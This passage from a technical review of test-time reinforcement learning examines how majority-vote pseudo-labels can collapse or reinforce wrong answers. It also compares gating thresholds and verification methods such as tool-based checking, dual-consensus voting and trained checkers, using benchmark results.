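If half the questions favour + and half favour −, the shared push starts at zero. Sampling noise then tips it slightly, say towards +. While p is between 0.21 and 0.79, F increases with z, so the push speeds up the questions that favour + and slows down the others, and the imbalance grows. Outside that range, F falls back towards zero as the favourite's lead grows, so the push has the opposite effect and the imbalance shrinks. A larger training set keeps questions undecided for longer, which gives the shared push more time to grow. If it grows enough, every question ends up with the same answer.

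The critical number of questions is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² · ln(F*/F(a)))

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the log-odds with which each question starts out preferring its favourite, and F* is the highest value of F, about 0.096. In simulations with λ = 0.1, the critical number was 189 when favourites started at 54%, 536 at 62% and 8,740 at 75%. When they started above 79%, no run collapsed, however many questions there were, because every question was already outside the range in which a shared bias can grow.

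This suggests that gating has a benefit that label accuracy does not measure, because a high threshold would restrict training to confident questions, which damp a shared bias. Ding proposes training on confident questions first but has not tried it. In the two-answer model, the threshold would have to be about 0.79, far above SCRL's 0.375, and it would exclude evenly split votes, which give GRPO its strongest signal. Training would still affect the rejected questions because they share v with the accepted ones. Any bias that developed would also change their answers, and they could then pass the gate with the common answer as their label.

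Ding also trained a small Transformer to decide whether the first three of six digits have a larger sum than the last three. A version in which no parameter could push all answers the same way never collapsed, but it did collapse when Ding added such a parameter back. The ordinary version collapsed more often when there were more questions and when it started out less confident, which matches what He and colleagues saw in language models.

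Initial confidence protected against collapse much less reliably than in the simulations. One confident network that should have been safe according to the theory still collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Ding also tried a bonus for keeping the two answers balanced across questions. The bonus stopped the network from giving the same answer everywhere, but accuracy still fell to chance because the network settled on some other arbitrary pattern. Checking whether different questions get the same answer would therefore miss some collapses.

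None of these tests used a pretrained language model, and one prediction seems to conflict with the runs that did. In Ding's simulations, larger groups of rollouts raise the critical number of questions, but He and colleagues' runs with the most rollouts collapsed first. Both results may hold, since Ding's model predicts only whether a run collapses, and larger groups could still speed up a collapse that would happen anyway.

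### Confidence stops helping the vote

Sharpening can also make a confidence score less useful even when every training label is right. Williams, Tureci and Narasimhan (2026), in *Adapter Thickets*, trained four models with GRPO on 2,000 mathematics problems, using the true answers. They then drew 160 responses to each test question and compared a plain majority vote with a vote among the responses with higher confidence, measured as average log-probability per token.

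Averaged over Williams and colleagues' settings, the confidence filter raised the accuracy of the vote by 0.51 points for untrained models, 0.43 points for models from earlier in training, and 0.01 points for fully trained models. They attribute the smaller gain to sharpening, which leaves few dissenting responses to filter. The models' mistakes had also become more alike. For Llama-3.1-8B, the correlation between errors rose from 0.28 to 0.46 between the first and last checkpoints measured, while the accuracy of single responses rose from 30.0% to 38.9%. The accuracy of its majority vote peaked at 58.5% and ended at 51.5%, below the untrained model's 55.6%.

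The result applies to gates only by analogy, because the filter compares responses to the same question and a gate compares questions. When Williams and colleagues pooled all questions, right responses still had a higher median log-probability than wrong ones in the fully trained models, so log-probability might be useful for a gate even though it wasn't for the filter. The fall in vote accuracy is more directly relevant, because the vote supplies the pseudo-label. For three of the four models, 160 votes from the untrained version gave more accurate labels than 160 from the trained version. With 16 votes, the two versions were about equally accurate on average.

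### Fixed and moving thresholds

A threshold can be adjusted in several ways as the model grows more confident. Suppose the leading answers to five questions start with vote shares of 0.15, 0.25, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.90, and each stage of training multiplies their odds by 2.72 without changing which answer leads. The table shows how many questions pass under each of four rules.

| Rule | At the start | After one stage | After two stages |
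|---|---|---|---|
| fixed threshold of 0.375 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| average vote share of the batch | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| highest 60% of the batch | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.375, applied to the untrained model's votes | 3 | 3 | 3 |

As the model grows more confident, the fixed threshold gradually stops filtering, and the other rules work better. But on AMC, where the newly admitted labels seem to have been mostly correct, the fixed threshold would have been the better rule.

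The simplest way to adjust the threshold is to raise it by hand between rounds. ScPO did this, but without a control run at the old value. A threshold computed from the batch needs no manual schedule. One option is to use the batch average, which is the idea behind FreeMatch. Another is to use a quantile and accept a fixed share, such as the highest 60%. This keeps coverage constant, but it accepts 60% of a batch even when every label is wrong, and it cannot rank questions once most of them have unanimous votes. In the FreeMatch comparison on images, keeping a preset share performed worst of all the rules.

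The best share of questions to keep also varies between models. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a classifier helps to select pseudo-labelled questions for training, and the setting p₂ controls how many are kept. A value of 0.1 worked best for Qwen3-1.7B-Base, whose classifier was less accurate, and 0.25 worked best for the other models. A quantile chosen for one model could therefore admit too many wrong labels when used with another.

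Basing the gate's decision on an earlier model prevents sharpening from changing it. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes the closest experiment, which froze the labels instead of the threshold. Majority votes were taken once from Qwen2.5-Math-7B before training and used as labels throughout. Training was much more stable than with labels from the current model, and performance was about the same, so updating the labels had gained little.

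In He and colleagues' run on a single round of votes, the model collapsed even though the labels were frozen. But the rollouts were frozen too, so the model kept training on responses it had written before the first update.

*RESTRAIN* comes closest to comparing frozen and current confidence, since its question weights worked better when frozen than when recalculated. It penalises majorities that fall below a fixed number of votes, so the penalties should become rarer as the model's answers agree more.

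*ConsistRM* (2026) trains models to judge other models' responses. It stores the pseudo-labels from every earlier iteration, averages them, and abstains when the current preference conflicts with their average. This should catch a preference that has recently flipped, much as MarginMatch does for images, but it would miss one that was wrong from the beginning. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes TTRL-Guard, which intervenes when correct answers disappear from the votes. Without an answer key, TTRL-Guard can only infer that they have disappeared.

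We know of no experiment that trains the same language model once with a fixed vote threshold and once with a moving one. The results with frozen labels and frozen weights give some reason to base the gate on the untrained model's votes rather than the current model's, at least for stability. However, such a gate never admits a question the model has since learned to answer. It would also accept group D, as would every other rule in the table, because the wrong answer was nearly unanimous before training began.

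## Experiments that check a confident majority by other means

In group D, 29 of 32 rollouts agree on a wrong answer, and no minimum vote share or margin can reject it without also rejecting the strongest correct majorities. Detecting the error requires information that doesn't depend on how often the model gives an answer. A panel of other models provides some of this information, although different models share many mistakes. Researchers have also tried running code, voting again with an altered copy of the model, comparing the reasoning behind each answer, and paying for a small number of true answers.

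### How a false majority grows

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a question whose right answer is C but for which the model's most common answer is B. The vote picks B, so only rollouts that end in B get a reward. The update makes B more likely, so B wins the next vote by a larger margin and the model becomes less able to correct itself.

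An example in *TRUER* has suitable vote counts for tracing this. Of 32 rollouts, 18 share a wrong answer, ten are right and four give other wrong answers. Under the sharpening formula of He and colleagues, with β = 1 and full updates, the expected votes are:

| | Wrong leader | Right answer | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| at the start | 18 | 10 | 4 |
| after one update | 25 | 5 | 2 |
| after two updates | 29 | 2 | 1 |

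Real training would take longer, but the vote on a question like group D's may well have been close earlier, when a check had more correct rollouts to work with.

### Running code before the vote

Liao and colleagues call their method T³RL. A second, small language model acts as the verifier. It reads the problem and one rollout, writes a Python program that computes the answer, and runs it. Its instructions are to work from the problem statement and use the rollout's reasoning only as a hint. A rollout counts as verified if the program's output matches its final answer. The vote then becomes

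votes for answer a = (unverified rollouts with a) + ω · (verified rollouts with a)

The answer with the most weighted votes becomes the pseudo-label, and the rewards work as in TTRL. With ω = 1 the method is TTRL, and with a very large ω only verified rollouts affect the pseudo-label. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, ω = 5 worked best on AIME 2024.

With ω = 5, even a verifier that never makes a mistake can't overturn a wrong answer that has more than five times as many votes as the right one before weighting. At the start of the example above, the right answer gets 50 weighted votes against 18 and becomes the label. After two updates, it gets 10 against 29 and loses. Group D's single right rollout would lose by 5 to 29.

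The verifier makes mistakes. Liao and colleagues measured 73.2% accuracy for the one they used with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. If it judged right and wrong rollouts equally well, the expected weighted votes at the start would be about 39 to 37, a narrow win. A much larger ω would let one verified rollout overturn 29 others, but one falsely verified rollout could do the same. In the experiments, counting only verified rollouts was less reliable than giving them a moderate weight.

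These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, with MATH-500 split by difficulty:

| Test set | TTRL (%) | T³RL (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500, level 1 | 95.0 | 95.2 | +0.2 |
| level 2 | 88.0 | 88.2 | +0.2 |
| level 3 | 85.0 | 87.3 | +2.3 |
| level 4 | 69.7 | 72.0 | +2.3 |
| level 5 | 47.0 | 49.0 | +2.0 |
| AMC | 48.9 | 50.9 | +2.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 15.8 | 20.8 | +5.0 |

T³RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of five models and three benchmarks, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. This consistency is better evidence for T³RL than Liao and colleagues' conclusion that harder problems benefit more. Their conclusion holds for relative gains, but in percentage points the gain on MATH-500 stops growing after level 3, and a five-point gain on AIME amounts to one and a half problems.

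The tool changed the majority label on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions, 10.8% of AMC questions and 5.4% of AIME questions. This model gained most on AIME, where the tool changed the smallest share of labels. A change can replace a right label with a wrong one, so these rates don't measure how many errors the tool removed.

About half of the AIME gain remained when the same verifier judged rollouts by reading alone, without code, which gave a score of 18.3%. The verifier is very unlikely to have supplied the answers, because it solves only 1.7% of AIME problems. When each trained model used code to verify its own rollouts, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B reached only 16.7%. Qwen3-4B reached 39.8%, close to the 40.0% it got with the outside verifier and above TTRL's 36.4%.

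Checking also saved computation. With 16 rollouts per question, T³RL scored 20.0% on AIME and used about 60% fewer tokens than TTRL with 64.

### When the tool confirms the mistake

A weak verifier can make training worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 32.0% on MATH-500 when Liao and colleagues trained it with a verifier of the same size, against 34.6% with TTRL. The verifier often wrote a program that printed the rollout's answer, which then counted as verified. Doing this every time would have given all rollouts the same weight, as in TTRL. But the verifier did it only some of the time, and at other times wrote programs that crashed, so it added noise to the vote.

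A program can run without errors and still solve the wrong problem. If 29 rollouts misread a question in the same way, and the verifier picks up the misreading from its hint, the code will confirm their answer. Running code mainly catches calculation errors, and Liao and colleagues also use this to explain why mathematics models gain more.

The tool helped far more on knights-and-knaves puzzles, where it could check the whole answer. Knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie, and the task is to work out who is who. The verifier still had to translate the statements correctly into logical constraints, but a solver program did the rest of the reasoning. Accuracy was 52.1% before training, 48.6% with TTRL and 78.5% with T³RL.

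The results also depended on which model used the tool. When Liao and colleagues let the trained model run code inside its own rollouts and then took an ordinary majority vote, performance fell below TTRL's. They suggest that coding errors mixed with reasoning errors and that the vote amplified both.

### A second vote from an altered copy

In *Dual Consensus*, Du, Cao and colleagues (2026) look for the extra information inside the model. They base their method, DCRL, on the assumption that a right answer survives a disturbance better than a popular wrong one.

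The current model, which they call the anchor, first writes 16 rollouts. A temporary copy then takes one gradient step on the loss −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability of each token in those rollouts. The loss is highest for tokens the model was sure of, so the step makes them less likely. This altered copy, the explorer, writes 16 more rollouts and is then discarded. If answer a has vote share p₀ in the first set and p₁ in the second, its score is the harmonic mean

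score(a) = 2p₀p₁ / (p₀ + p₁)

and the answer with the highest score becomes the label. The harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller share, so an answer needs support in both votes.

Suppose a wrong answer has 60% of the first vote and the right one has 30%. If the right answer keeps its 30% in the second vote, it wins only if the wrong answer falls below 20%. In group D, the right answer has 3% of the first vote, so its score can't exceed about 0.06 even if every explorer rollout is right. For the right answer to win, the wrong answer would have to drop from 91% in the first vote to about 3% in the second. With only 16 anchor rollouts, an answer with a 3% probability is missing from the first vote about 60% of the time, which makes its score zero.

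DCRL differs from TTRL in two other ways. First, if the anchor's majority answer isn't the label, rollouts that give it still get a reward of 0.5. This softens the penalty if the new label is wrong, but it can also keep rewarding a false majority. GRPO still pushes the model towards the old majority whenever the average reward is below 0.5, which happens when more rollouts give neither answer than give the label. In group C, three rollouts are right, eight give the leading wrong answer and 21 are scattered across other answers, so this would happen even if DCRL had found the right label. Second, the model trains on the explorer's rollouts only once the average vote share over recent steps exceeds one half.

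Du and colleagues trained three models on about 14,000 competition problems and tested them on eight benchmarks. With Qwen3-8B-Base, DCRL scored 79.2% on MATH-500 and TTRL 78.3%. The averages over all eight were:

| | TTRL (%) | DCRL (%) | GRPO with true answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.8 | 31.4 | 31.5 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 46.4 | 47.4 | 47.8 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 50.2 | 50.9 | 53.5 |

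The second vote explains little of the gain on the largest model. When Du and colleagues used only the anchor's vote to choose the label and kept the rest of DCRL, the MATH-500 score fell only to 78.7%, and the average over five benchmarks fell from 56.3% to 56.0%. Removing the half reward instead lowered that average to 55.4%.

The method is also sensitive to the size of the disturbance. Its benchmark average was 56.3% at the best step size, 55.3% at a third of that size and 54.5% at five thirds. TTRL averaged about 55.5% on the same benchmarks, so a moderately wrong step size removes the method's advantage. Choosing a good step size would require labelled questions.

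Du and colleagues prove that DCRL finds the right answer where majority voting fails, but they assume that the disturbance nearly eliminates the wrong answer while the right one survives. That assumption may not hold for a systematic error, because the two votes come from nearly the same weights and the disturbance lowers the probability of confident tokens whether they lead to a right answer or a wrong one. Du and colleagues acknowledge that under severe bias both votes can produce the same wrong answer, which training then reinforces.

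### Comparing answers instead of counting them

Sitong Wu, Haoru Tan and colleagues presented self-reflective TTRL (SR-TTRL) at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Their paper shares the title *Beyond Majority Voting* with the SCOPE paper but describes a different method. SR-TTRL targets questions on which the right answer is in the minority. The model groups its rollouts by final answer and summarises the main reasoning steps of one representative from each group. It then compares the summaries and uses the answer from the most plausible one as the label.

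In group D, the wrong answer with 29 votes and the right answer with one vote would each contribute one summary. This gives the right answer a much better chance than a vote would, but it also takes away some of the protection a correct majority gets from having 29 votes. On AIME 2024, SR-TTRL raised Qwen3-8B's score from 29.1% to 55.8%. That is 9.1 points higher than with TTRL, a difference of just under three problems.

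The judge is still the model that made the mistake, as it is in *CoVerRL* and *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*.

*TRUER* reports how much a checker improves when trained with known correct answers. The checker is a separate Qwen3 model that scores a solution from 0 to 9 and accepts it at 5 or more. Before this training, it accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers in one set of TTRL rollouts. After training on labelled solutions to other questions, with extra weight on majority answers that were wrong and minority answers that were right, it accepted 18.4%.

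During TTRL, this checker first examines the leading answer. If it rejects that answer, it examines the runner-up, and if it rejects both, the question yields no reward. On the question with 18 wrong and ten right rollouts, correct judgements would reward the ten right rollouts instead. In group D, the runner-up is also wrong and the right answer is third, so the best possible outcome is no reward.

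On 92,160 rollouts from one training run, the checker removed 73.1% of the rewards that majority voting gave to wrong rollouts. The number of correct rewards fell by only 2.1%, partly because the checker recovered some through runner-up answers. In a direct comparison, filters based on the vote margin kept fewer correct rewards than the checker when they removed a similar number of wrong ones.

The checker can work with very few labelled problems. For the 2023 AMC problems, its training used 20 labelled problems from the 2024 contest, with ten more for calibration. Over three training runs, Qwen3-1.7B averaged 55.4% with TTRL, 60.0% with the checker and 64.7% with the true answers to the training questions.

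### Labels used only to measure the gate

True answers can also show how often a gate is wrong. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* counts voting failures on MATH-500, with nine rollouts per problem and no gate:

| | GPT-4.1 mini (%) | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct (%) |
|---|---|---|
| a wrong answer outvotes the right one | 28.4 | 27.2 |
| of these, the right answer appears but loses | 6.6 | 6.6 |
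| of these, the right answer never appears | 21.8 | 20.6 |

Methods that choose a different answer from the same rollouts could correct at most the 6.6%. On the rest, the only safe choice is to abstain, although larger groups of rollouts would contain more right answers. The failure rates are probably somewhat too high, because the rollouts stopped at 1,024 tokens and a program compared the answers as text.

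The paper argues that agreement without labels can't reveal this failure rate. A random sample of accepted questions with true answers can. For a fixed threshold, the number of labels needed is roughly

n = 1.96² · e(1 − e) / d²

where e is the expected error rate among accepted questions and d is the margin of error at 95% confidence. If we expect 20% of accepted labels to be wrong and want to know the rate to within five points, we need 3.84 · 0.16 / 0.0025, or 246 labels. With a coverage of 50%, the gate would have to process about 492 questions to find them, but only the accepted ones need labels. This is affordable for a training set of 14,000 problems. For the 30 problems of AIME, it makes no sense, since labelling them all would be cheaper.

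The calculation no longer holds if the same labels are also used to choose the threshold, because the threshold that looks best on those labels does so partly by chance. When the certificates paper picked the best of 25 settings for GPT-4.1 mini on grade-school problems, a nominal 95% upper bound on the error was too low in 22.5% of trials.

Its own bound allows for this choice, and also for checking the results after every label and stopping at any time. For M candidate settings and a permitted failure probability δ, it states that

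n · [ê ln(ê/e) + (1 − ê) ln((1 − ê)/(1 − e))] ≤ ln M + ln(2√n · n(n + 1)/δ)

where ê is the measured error rate and e is now the true one. The paper applies it to ways of answering questions, but it works for thresholds too if n counts the accepted questions. With 246 labels, a measured error of 20%, four thresholds and δ = 0.05, the true error could be as high as 38%. Testing 24 thresholds would raise this only to 39%, so most of the cost comes from the freedom to stop at any time. If we fix the sample size in advance, the right-hand side shrinks to ln(M/δ) and the limit for four thresholds falls to 28%.

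### Why the estimate ages

Any such estimate applies to the model that produced the votes. Training changes both the labels and the set of questions that pass the gate. In runs with majority-vote labels, *When Self-Belief Misleads* found that label accuracy kept falling before test performance collapsed. A certificate from the first step would not have reflected this decline. When the same experiment excluded the wrong labels, performance stayed stable.

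The true answers don't change, so a trainer can take new votes on the labelled questions at every checkpoint and count the errors again. The sample should come from all questions, not just those the gate accepted at first, because others will pass later. The sampled questions should also stay in training with their pseudo-labels. The model is never rewarded for its wrong answers to questions outside the training set, so measuring errors on those questions could make the gate look safer than it is.

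That means knowingly training on some wrong labels, which could be avoided by using true answers instead. CARE, the method in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, obtains true answers for 20% of the questions during training, and it outperformed TTRL across several model families. It tries to pick the questions on which a true answer would change the GRPO advantages most, measured as the distance between the lists of advantages with and without the true answer. For 32 rollouts, that distance is 10.6 for the split of 18, ten and four, 10.0 for group D, and 5.7 for a wrong label when no rollout is right. Computing the distance requires the true answer, so CARE has to predict the distance from the rollouts before deciding which answers to obtain.
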